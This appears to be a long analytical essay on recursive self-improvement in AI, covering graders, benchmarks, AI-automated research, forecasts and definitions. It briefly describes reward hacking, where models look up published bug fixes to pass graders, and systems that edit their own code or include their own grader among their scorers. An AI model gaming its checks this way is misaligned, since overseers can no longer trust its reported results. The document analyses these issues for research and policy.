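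People in the trade disagree about what makes this difficult. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that the problem is a shortage of experts. His company trains models to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads), and it has a limited pool of top specialists to hire from. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts aren't that hard to find, and that the bottleneck is managing them and checking their work. Contractors may, for instance, secretly use a language model to write the tasks. Either way, the number of good tasks grows more slowly than the budget.

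A typical task costs $200 to $2,000, and Mechanize estimates that a company spends about $2,400 on computation to train on it. Human work therefore makes up roughly 8% to 45% of the combined cost. That is a large share for an input said to be losing importance, although these figures exclude the computation spent on pretraining.

The best reply is that setting a problem takes less skill than solving it. A model could set itself puzzles slightly beyond its ability, learn from them, and then understand the field well enough to set harder ones. This is most plausible where success is simple to measure. In other fields, whoever writes the exercises usually needs to know the field already.

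Human input can also shrink without disappearing. Suppose an engineer needs five days to build an environment, and a model learns to draft it so that the engineer spends only half a day checking. The same staff can then produce ten times as many environments. Engineers' time still limits how many get built, but showing that people remain involved doesn't show that progress stays slow.

### Graders built by people

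After DeepSeek released R1, Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI scaling, argued that nobody yet knew whether any amount of computation could turn R1's kind of training into recursive self-improvement. He thought that the quantity and quality of graders limited this training, and that developing graders was hard to automate.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's paper both had graphs of scores rising with more training, but Nesov pointed out that neither discussed what would happen if a company added computation without adding gradable tasks. Altman and Amodei hinted at much more to come, which could mean, for example, more reinforcement learning, longer chains of reasoning, or more handmade tasks and graders. If it meant handmade tasks, the rise in scores would partly measure how much work people were putting into those tasks.

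Based on the figures in DeepSeek's longer paper, R1-Zero trained on each problem about four times, if the run drew evenly on the whole reasoning set. With so little repetition, R1-Zero's steady improvement is weak evidence of how far a company could get by reusing the same problems many times.

Good graders are hard to build because models find ways around them. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key requirement, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the published solution or find it in a later version of the code. Closing such gaps takes many rounds of testing, and a more capable model may find gaps that an earlier one missed.

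A grader can also be sound but too narrow, because programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in how well they are designed. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes. It is therefore harder to stop relying on people for graders than for problems, since a bad grader trains the model to do the wrong thing, while a useless problem only wastes computation.

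Nesov's argument supports the claim about pace, but he left open whether there is a ceiling. AlphaZero became better than any person under rules that people wrote, so a human-built grader does not limit a model to human ability. Forethought's essay similarly argues that experts can already build environments that produce better training data than human demonstrations. Whether models can build trustworthy graders for themselves is a separate, experimental question.

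### Benchmarks that define "better"

Even a company with an excellent grader for every task would still have to decide which tasks matter and whether a new model is better overall. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He imagines an AI doing research inside a data centre. It has just changed how the next model learns, and it can check the change only against the tests it has. In Reed's deliberately silly example, a model might improve for years on a test of the ability to become US president without getting any closer to winning an election.

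Reed extends this argument with the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that what customers want and will pay for becomes known only when millions of them make choices. A data centre can't simulate that information correctly because it doesn't exist until the choices happen. He therefore expects an isolated AI system to improve endlessly on its own tests but do badly in the outside world.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio accepts that RLVR has produced real gains and that code is both checkable and central to building AI. But he objects to the inference that models must also be advancing in whatever else they would need to improve themselves.

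AI research may be less exposed to this problem than most work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that companies mainly care whether a new method makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and that they can find out by trying it. Transformer had quoted him in July as a sceptic who suspected that models would need huge amounts of expert demonstrations in every field. By November he expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

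His reply works for efficiency, because a company can directly measure how much computation it takes to reach a given score. It works less well for intelligence, because the company must again rely on its benchmarks to decide which of two models is smarter. Forethought's essay suggests developing a learning method on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones. The AlphaZero method, for example, can learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Reed doubts that even this would be enough without a varied supply of real problems.

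### The "self" and the microphone

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He quotes a technical paper: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". On that view, it makes sense to ask what signal each automated step uses and how well it substitutes for human judgment.

Whether R1 improved itself depends on what counts as the system. The model did not improve by itself, because its answer keys, tests and hand-edited examples came from outside. If the system is DeepSeek as a whole, it did improve itself in a sense, but that system includes the engineers and annotators. It would be a mistake to credit the whole company's progress to the model.

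Salvaggio also worries about a lack of variety. A company can run thousands of AI agents at once, but they are copies with the same training, so they tend to pursue similar ideas. He cites a study in which agents tried to answer the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and stuck with approaches that weren't working.

He compares a closed improvement loop to a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the speaker's sound, the amplifier boosts it, and the speaker plays it again, louder. The frequency that the room and equipment amplify most grows fastest and soon drowns out everything else.

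This does explain how a loop can amplify something without adding information, and how a slight initial preference can become dominant. Agents that choose new tasks based on their previous ones could narrow their range of tasks in the same way, and Salvaggio is referring to task selection when he says that such systems converge.

For training on tasks that already have a good grader, though, the amplifier comparison is only an illustration. An amplifier boosts whatever reaches it, but a grader rejects failures, which is how AlphaZero could improve by training only on its own games. The comparison also doesn't show how much outside input a system needs, or whether that input has to come from people. Salvaggio describes a "fully enclosed" system that nothing can redirect, and he says supplying the missing variety is not impossible.

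### A ceiling or a slower pace

Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) makes the clearest claim that self-improvement has a ceiling. It summarises a paper by Hector Zenil, whose mathematical model shows a statistical system degenerating as its external input falls, a process known as model collapse. Hackaday concludes that language models constantly need data from people. But external input can also come from non-human sources, such as a proof checker or a computer that runs the model's code. If Zenil's mathematics describes real training well, it shows that a system with no external input can improve only so far, but not how much of that input must come from people.

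Reed's argument about markets includes the claim that no data centre cut off from the economy can become good at most jobs, however long it runs. He still expects superintelligence to arrive, but through years of deployment in which companies put models to work and learn from the results, so human activity would limit the pace.

Transformer's argument is also about pace. It challenges forecasts of a very fast takeoff, in which AI systems automate AI research, generate their own data and environments, and reach superhuman ability across most fields in under a year. A lack of data could delay this without stopping progress. Models don't understand messy real-world settings well enough to simulate them, and they can't learn to without data from those settings. Self-driving cars followed a path somewhat like AlphaZero's self-play, but took decades instead of hours because safety and practical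 concerns slowed every round of learning. Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mostly about timing, with the slower side expecting the major advances to take five years, 20 years or longer. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) likewise holds that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

Forethought's essay offers the most developed reply. It grants that data will get harder to improve once models pass the best human experts, because there will be no better humans to copy. It also grants that new techniques will lack the millions of tutorials and code samples that taught models about current ones. But progress can still accelerate if each step gets harder by the same proportion. For example, if successive improvements would have taken 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, the total would be 24 months. If every step takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9,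 4.5 months and so on, for a total of 36 months.

The reply depends on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled at each step, the same improvements would take 12 months each and progress wouldn't accelerate. The Forethought essay gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but its view that data problems are unlikely to more than double the length of the explosion is a judgement rather than a measurement. The essay also concedes that data could significantly delay the earlier stage, in which AI systems first match human AI researchers. The length of that delay depends largely on how well skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over to tasks that had no training environment.

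## The case that the loop to watch is AI doing AI research

Someone at an AI company has to decide which skills to train next, build the environments, repair the graders and think of better methods. A third group in the dispute expects AI systems to take over this work. This group sees the training cycle as one ingredient of AI progress, and research as the way to improve that cycle.

A company that only repeats the cycle applies the same method with more computation, which in Jones's Hex experiments produced improvement at a steady rate. Research changes the method, as when DeepSeek's engineers gave up on tree search, had the model write out whole answers, and got more improvement from the same computation. An AI system that made such choices well would improve the process that produces its successors, and those successors might make even better choices.

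In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought guesses that only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with an AI system as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. How much the extra copies would add is one of the main points of disagreement.

### How the two loops join

In April 2026 Anthropic published a small project relevant to both loops. Anthropic says a group of AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a version of the grading problem, because the model a company wants to train may already be better than any available grader.

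The weak supervisor's own performance sets a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers sets a ceiling. The measure of success is how much of the gap a method closes:

share recovered = (score reached − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computation. As an invented example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the researchers' method would score 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents came up with the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other.

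With a better way of learning from a weak grader, a company could train models on work that it can't currently mark well. The resulting model would be a more capable researcher and could take on the next grading problem. In this case, the agents improved a grading method at small scale, but it didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the research didn't produce a stronger model.

*Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes another test, PostTrainBench, in which agents run the training themselves. Each agent gets a small open model and one benchmark, and has to fine-tune the model to score as high as it can. By April 2026 the best agents reached a weighted average of 25% to 28%, while the versions tuned by researchers at the companies that made the models scored 51%. The agents could aim at a single benchmark, while the human teams had to make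 general-purpose models but had a company's resources.

The training cycle also helps the research loop. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert explains that synthetic data made experiments in the later stages of training cheaper and much quicker to set up, and he links this speed to today's arguments about RSI. Synthetic data only began to work with models about as good as GPT-4. Better models therefore make better training data, which lets human and AI researchers try more ideas.

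The same process can also pass on faults. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a LessWrong post, warns that AI systems doing AI research would by default focus on what they can measure, in a spiral of "RLVR for doing RLVR". If a flawed grader trains a research agent, and that agent builds the next grader, the flaw may persist in later models.

### How much of AI research is routine

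Clark thinks AI systems can already automate much of the engineering in AI development, and perhaps all of it. He bases this on several benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a published result from the paper's code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months. Anthropic also asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

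Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the overall trend. But in all of these benchmarks, somebody has already chosen the goal and the way to measure success, and adding more benchmarks like them doesn't correct for this shared flaw. They are good evidence of how well AI can carry out research, but weak evidence of its ability to choose what to research.

He answers that most AI research doesn't need much originality. Researchers take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, see what breaks, fix that and enlarge it again. Ideas as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. A fairly uncreative AI system could therefore keep improving itself, though more slowly than an inventive one.

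Clark isn't sure that this is enough. He mentions a team that tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model produced 13 solutions, and the team thought one of them was mildly interesting. He also finds it a slightly bad sign that people's main example of machine creativity is still Move 37, a surprising move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played ten years earlier.

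Anthropic made much the same argument a month later in a piece Clark co-wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro, so the two are better counted as one argument than as independent support. But the later piece adds a test of research judgement. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done.

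The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The staff deliberately picked moments where the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. On another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is the more useful result, though a Claude model did the judging.

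Anthropic draws two conclusions. The much safer one is that progress will speed up even if Claude never learns to pick good research problems, because each person can direct far more work. This needs little extrapolation, since Claude already writes most of the company's code. The bolder one is that models will learn "research taste" as they learned to explain jokes, after failing at it for a while. That may be right, but a test of choosing next steps within a session is weak evidence that a model could choose a research programme for the next year.

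AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. By autumn 2026, he says, an OpenAI system had taken just 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without either ability. He thinks AI research needs them even less, since the field has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory.

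His example is the transformer. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, was useful for handling long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a system that has read everything and never gets tired might find many other combinations that people have missed.

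Douglas, however, knows in hindsight which combination to pick. A system without hindsight must also pay for the combinations that fail, and a large training run costs far more than checking a proof. It can save money by testing ideas on small models, but only if the results hold for large ones, and the result of Anthropic's supervision project did not hold cleanly.

Patel also answers people who think progress depends on human data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared pretraining datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better architectures, but the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without being experts in any other field, so an AI system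 that can do machine-learning research could do it too.

This is a good reply to the claim that every improvement in data needs new experts. It doesn't help much with Reed's problem of skills that nobody has recorded, because a filter can only select from existing text.

### The forecasts

In May 2026 Clark estimated about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved. He gave 2027 only a 30% chance because it might require creative insight, though he thought someone might demonstrate the process with a smaller model within a year or two. If it hasn't happened at the frontier by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has some fundamental deficiency. That seems too quick, since companies might also decide that an unsupervised frontier run is too expensive or unsafe.

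Anthropic gives no probability or date for full RSI. It considers three futures: the trend stalls, AI does most of the development while people keep setting directions, or AI systems build their own successors. It thinks the first is unlikely and that its evidence points to the second.

Patel has the shortest timeline of the three. In November 2026 he wrote that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expects systems at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and finds 2027 plausible. Earlier in the year he would have said most of a decade. He expects such fast progress because he assumes that automated research would make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

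Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an AI system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His essay separates several milestones that people conflate when they discuss timelines, and the forecasts here also concern different milestones. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast that Patel hosted, Ege Erdil put the chance of a later milestone at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. That milestone was an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI systems more competent than any human expert. Someone could consistently accept both Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% by expecting an AI system to build its successor, but the successor to be only modestly better.

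### Where the gains leak away

Many people who deny a runaway accept that AI systems now help to build AI systems. Ramez Naam grants this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Lambert thinks RSI requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, improvements that grow from one model to the next, and no loss of efficiency as the process runs. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, leaving what he calls "lossy self-improvement", with progress that looks closer to a straight line than an exponential.

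The first loss is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's average error at predicting text it hasn't seen, but Lambert says this often doesn't produce a model that people find more useful. The best researchers balance many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting there without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, which promised to automate model design but never changed his job.

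Patel disagrees. He considers loss on unseen text the basis of progress in pretraining, and adds tests that don't depend on any one training method, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. He also points out that good learning methods tend to spread. Researchers built the transformer for translation, for example, and it also worked for images. The history supports him on methods. But he also says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem and can't edit his videos, which is the kind of gap between measured and useful ability that worries Lambert.

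Lambert's second loss is diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. Like Salvaggio, he expects copies of an agent to pursue similar ideas, and somebody also has to supervise them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but Lambert thinks few people could make good use of 30 or 40, let alone find 300 tasks a day for them. Clark notes that one agent can already manage others, which would relieve the human supervisor. Lambert expects AI managers to soon reach the same limit, and they would not make the copies' ideas more varied.

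Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that both Lambert and Anthropic use, shows how a small unautomated remainder can hold everything back. Let h be the share of the original work that still proceeds at human speed, and s the factor by which AI speeds up the rest:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If people still do 5% of the work and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the whole process goes about 6.9 times faster. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the process would go at most 20 times faster. Anthropic already faces a version of this limit, because its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

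The third loss comes from resources and politics. Research budgets run to billions of dollars, and Lambert doubts that any company would give AI systems computation on that scale to experiment with on their own. People will keep arguing over who gets the chips. He doesn't think this friction is large, but he expects it to remain however good the models become.

All three draw on what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In support, Lambert quotes a claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence here because it concerns human inventors, while the dispute is about what happens when the number and ability of researchers grow quickly. Lambert argues convincingly that there will be losses, but he doesn't estimate their size, and a process can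 accelerate despite substantial losses at every step.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes about this in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor, which Ball thinks has never happened.

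Ball applied the distinction to a November 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. He suspects that human researchers specified those tasks, following goals set by managers, so he counts the finding as good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion. The distinction also supports his view that people should keep practical control of AI development but governments shouldn't ban the use of AI to improve AI. His employer would benefit from that position, although this doesn't make the distinction wrong.

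Ball's examples are clear because nobody would say that a railway planned anything. AI research has many cases in between:

| Work | People decide | The AI system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | The goal, the checks and the measure | How to rewrite the code |
| PostTrainBench | The model to train and the test to raise | How to train it |
| Anthropic's supervision project | The problem and the scoring rubric | Which hypotheses to try, and how |
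| Strong recursion | Nothing | What to build, and how |

A person specifies something in every row except the last, but the amount they specify varies greatly. Anthropic describes a similar range among its own employees. A junior engineer is told to fix an export button, a more experienced one is told to find out why a network slows down, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. A person could also specify only "Make the next model better", which would leave nearly every decision to the AI system.

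The jobs in AI research won't all move along this range at once, either. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists some of them, including writing code, running large computing systems, finding data and checking safety. An AI system may soon do all of a programmer's typing, yet be much slower to learn how to negotiate for scientific papers that nobody has digitised. The order is hard to predict, since designing algorithms looked safer from automation than most of these jobs until DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

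Ball's distinction is clearest on control. A company could own a model that can build its successor alone, which is what Clark forecasts, and still require staff to approve every training run. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore differ in whether people can stop or redirect the work.

The line is much less useful for predicting speed. By Amdahl's law, cutting the human share of the work from 5% to 1% raises the limit on the overall speed-up from 20 times to 100 times, even though people are still involved in both cases. The limit disappears only when the human share reaches zero, and then computation and the time experiments take would set the pace. Ball accepts that weak recursion alone could bring faster progress than any so far.

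Humans could also end up directing less of the work without anyone deciding that they should. Ball's earlier essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading company would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. If a company had 5,000 employees and 500,000 agents, each employee would have 100 agents to direct, and Lambert thinks few people can use even 30 or 40 well. The company would then have to leave most of the agents idle or let AI systems direct them.

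## What would count as recursive self-improvement

People would disagree about whether a company had reached recursive self-improvement (RSI) even if its AI agents directed other agents. Some would ask whether a person had approved the final model. Others think AI companies reached RSI years ago.

The definition matters for policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* calls for oversight of models capable of RSI. It defines RSI as a compounding loop in which a system makes itself more capable and then uses the improved version to make further improvements, and it says this is already emerging at leading companies. A rule with a looser definition could cover every company whose engineers write code with AI. If a rule applied only when no humans took part, a company could easily avoid it by keeping one person to approve each training run.

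### What people mean by it

In its loosest sense, RSI means that AI helps the people who build AI get more done. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article from 19 September, reports that some AI companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to improving models. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said in the article that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Willison (2026) labels his posts on the subject "when AI systems help train their successors". Altman's "larval" RSI of June 2025 also fits this sense.

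In January 2025, Gwern used the term differently, to mean a model that improves by training on its own outputs. Many technical papers use it for this kind of training loop, or for agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. For *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 as of 17 October 2026, including 106 that had appeared since the start of September. In 114 of the papers, researchers had built and tested a self-improving system, and 90 of those 114 papers called the system RSI.

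In its strictest common use, "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) means that a system builds its successor without human help, which is how Anthropic defines it. Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in *RSI is the new AGI*, a TechCrunch article from May 2026, that companies were using AI for as much of their research as they could, but that in the classic definition "there are no humans needed".

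An older definition could overlap with all three because it doesn't specify how many people take part. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky defined RSI in the 2000s as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance at some task. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) traced the vocabulary back to Good's 1965 paper and found that most of the terms were never reused after they were coined. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that caught on, though writers evidently don't agree on what it means.

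### A survey of 1,250 papers

Salvaggio's line about signals that replace human judgment comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey published in July 2026 and the most systematic attempt to sort out this vocabulary. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) searched arXiv for papers from 2024 to 2026 on seven lines of work, including self-rewarding training, self-modifying agents and automated AI research. They removed irrelevant results, which left 871 papers, then added 379 on topics the original searches had covered poorly: grading methods, training a model while it is in use, and self-play without outside data.

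The counts are approximate because keyword rules sorted the papers by title and abstract, and one person corrected the mistakes. The team estimates that about one in seven of the added papers is only marginally relevant, and the proportions partly reflect what the team chose to search for. About three quarters of the papers date from 2026, which is too recent to know which results will last. The counts also leave out unpublished work inside AI companies.

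The survey classifies each paper along two axes. One is what the system improves:

| What the system improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | Revising an answer or saving a new skill | 393 |
| Its weights, through a training phase | Learning from its own correct answers | 340 |
| Its evaluator | Training a better judge of answers | 318 |
| AI research itself | Discovering a new training method | 139 |

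The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

The other axis is loop closure, which the survey defines by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", a program or model supplies the validation signal, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. R1 had humans on the loop, because programs graded most of the reasoning while engineers watched the results and decided what to do next.

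The survey's main distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended RSI. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended RSI changes both the system and "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself", with no fixed external anchor. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed study bounded self-refinement with a human on the loop.

A closed loop can still be bounded. AlphaZero's loop was closed because nobody reviewed its games one by one, but the rules of Go never changed, so by this definition it was doing bounded self-refinement, however strong it became.

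The definition of open-ended RSI also combines changing the learning algorithm with changing the standards for judging improvement, though either can happen without the other. An AI system might invent a much better learning algorithm and still have to pass the same fixed tests, so the definition would neither clearly include nor clearly exclude it. Another system might rewrite its own grading standards and keep its learning algorithm. The first sounds more like the start of an intelligence explosion, and the second more like a system that has drifted from its original goal.

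Chen, Wang and Qu gave evaluators their own category because "better" is undefined in any of these loops without one. They rank proof checkers as the most reliable signal, followed by tests and other results of running code, then learned judges, and finally the model's own confidence. Systems have generally improved more where the signal was more reliable, although the researchers call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

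The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system that improves its agents and their evaluators together, shows why it matters when a system can change its evaluator. Each new evaluator has to pass a check against a fixed reference, but the panel that scored the system's theorem-proving agent included one of its own graders. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, without that grader the agent scored 4.03 and a version engineered by people scored 4.08, so the agent matched the human design but didn't beat it.

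### Four tests

The survey's axes record what changes and who checks it. They don't record whether a system gets better at improving, or whether progress speeds up. With those added, there are four things to ask about any supposed case of RSI:

1. Does the change persist? A model may reason its way to a better answer and be exactly the same model afterwards.
2. Does it improve the thing that does the improving? A model can get better at chemistry without getting any better at training models.
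3. Who supplies the goals, problems and grades? This is loop closure in a broader sense than the survey's, because someone who never checks a result may still have decided what to work on.
4. Does the rate of progress rise? A process can improve a system for years at a steady pace.

It is hard to tell whether the improver has got better, because its results also depend on the agent it edits. Suppose either of two editing procedures would add 10 points to agent A's score and 80 to agent B's, because B has more obvious faults. If the earlier procedure is tested on A and the later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good even though the two are equally effective. A rising score over many rounds has the same problem, since the agent and its editor change together.

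The remedy is what Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers identical copies of a starting system and the same budget, then compare the results. Of the 26 self-described RSI studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four met this standard. One of the four studied MetaRSI, a system that updates its own improvement procedure. From the same starting system, the updated procedure added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. So a system can pass the test, at least on coding and science questions.

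A better improver doesn't necessarily speed up progress. If each new version is 10% more effective than the last, but the next improvement is 20% harder to find, each step takes about 9% longer than the one before (1.2 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.09). Progress then slows down even though the improver keeps getting better. LessWrong's entry on RSI does not account for this when it says that a system able to improve its own ability to improve will gain exponentially more at each step. Progress can also speed up without a better improver, if a company buys more chips.

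### Applying the tests

| Process | Does the change persist? | Does it improve the improver? | Who supplies goals, problems and grades? | Does progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning alone | No, unless something saves the result | No | The user sets the problem, and the model checks its own work | No |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Yes | Indirectly at most | People choose the tasks, and a larger model supplies the answers | No |
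| Repeated training cycle | Yes | Disputed | Mostly people, though programs do much of the grading | Not shown |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Partly | People choose the benchmarks and the rules of the search | Not shown |
| AI-assisted research | Yes | Yes, if newer models help researchers more | People set the direction, and AI does a growing share of the rest | Disputed |
| Fully automated research | Yes | Only if each successor is a better researcher | AI systems, perhaps under a broad human goal | Unknown |

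A model normally keeps nothing from its reasoning after a task ends, but many agents now save notes or write themselves reusable "skills", which are instructions with some code attached. These skills don't necessarily make the agent better. On the SkillsBench benchmark, skills written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models made no measurable difference.

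Naam divides self-improvement into five types, from more productive researchers to a runaway loop, and he counts strong models training weaker ones as early progress. This kind of distillation doesn't change the teacher. It helps the teacher only if the company then uses the student, which is cheaper to run, to generate training data, and at that point the company is running the training cycle.

The training cycle is the most contested case, because people disagree about what the improver is. If it is the model that produces the training answers, it gets better each round, as Gwern argues. If it is the training method, which engineers designed, the cycle does not change it. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) takes the second view of most existing systems. It examined 45 of them and found that the procedure for making improvements hardly ever changed, so that "nothing improves the loop". Of these systems,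 69% relied on a machine-checkable target, such as a test suite or an answer key.

A test that swaps the teacher model could settle part of this dispute. A company would take one model from an early round and one from a late round, and have each produce training data from the same problems with the same amount of computation. It would then train a separate copy of one base model on each set of data. If the copy trained on the late model's data performed better, the cycle would have produced a better teacher, but this wouldn't show that the advantage grows with each round.

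### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the 2025 system tests changes on coding benchmarks instead. It changes the code of an agent, meaning the prompts, tools and control program around a language model. In each round, it picks parent agents from an archive, has them modify their own code to produce new agents, tests these and adds the successful ones to the archive. It keeps a population of agents because one that looks unpromising may still have good descendants.

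*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) treats self-improvement as a coding task. This is the best reason to think the system gets better at improving itself, because the agent that edits the code is itself a coding agent. If it gets better at coding in general, it should also get better at editing agents.

The table entry is only "partly" for two reasons. The system can't change how it maintains the archive or chooses parents, which the paper leaves for future work. Later research on self-modifying coding agents also found that an agent's own benchmark score can differ from how well its descendants do. The developers did compare runs in which the editing agent could change with runs in which it stayed fixed. That comparison can show whether letting the editor change helps over a whole run. But the agents being edited differ between runs, so it can't show that a later editor would improve the same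 agent more than an earlier one would.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, with making the modification procedure editable. This removes a restriction, but an agent may make the procedure worse by editing it. The test of whether Hyperagents' improvements carried over to new settings moved the agent that does the tasks along with the agent that does the editing, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng didn't count it as a swap test.

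### Research with and without people

In AI-assisted research, the improver is a team of people and models. If each new model makes the team more productive, the improver gets better, which Ball calls weak recursion. It is harder to tell whether this speeds up progress. Language models were improving quickly before they could contribute much to research, so fast progress alone doesn't show that they are accelerating it. To show that, one would have to know how much slower a company would have been without its models.

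AI research doesn't necessarily go better without people either. Ajeya Cotra of METR separates three milestones that people tend to conflate when they say "no humans needed". At "adequacy", AI systems could continue the research if everyone left, though perhaps slowly and badly. At "parity", AI systems alone do as well as people alone. At "supremacy", AI systems alone do better than people and AI together. Cotra wrote that she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. A company at that stage would meet Toner's definition of RSI, but its research would slow down if its researchers left.

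Chen, Wang and Qu judge A-Evolve-Training to be the published system closest to full automation. It ran four rounds of post-training on a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

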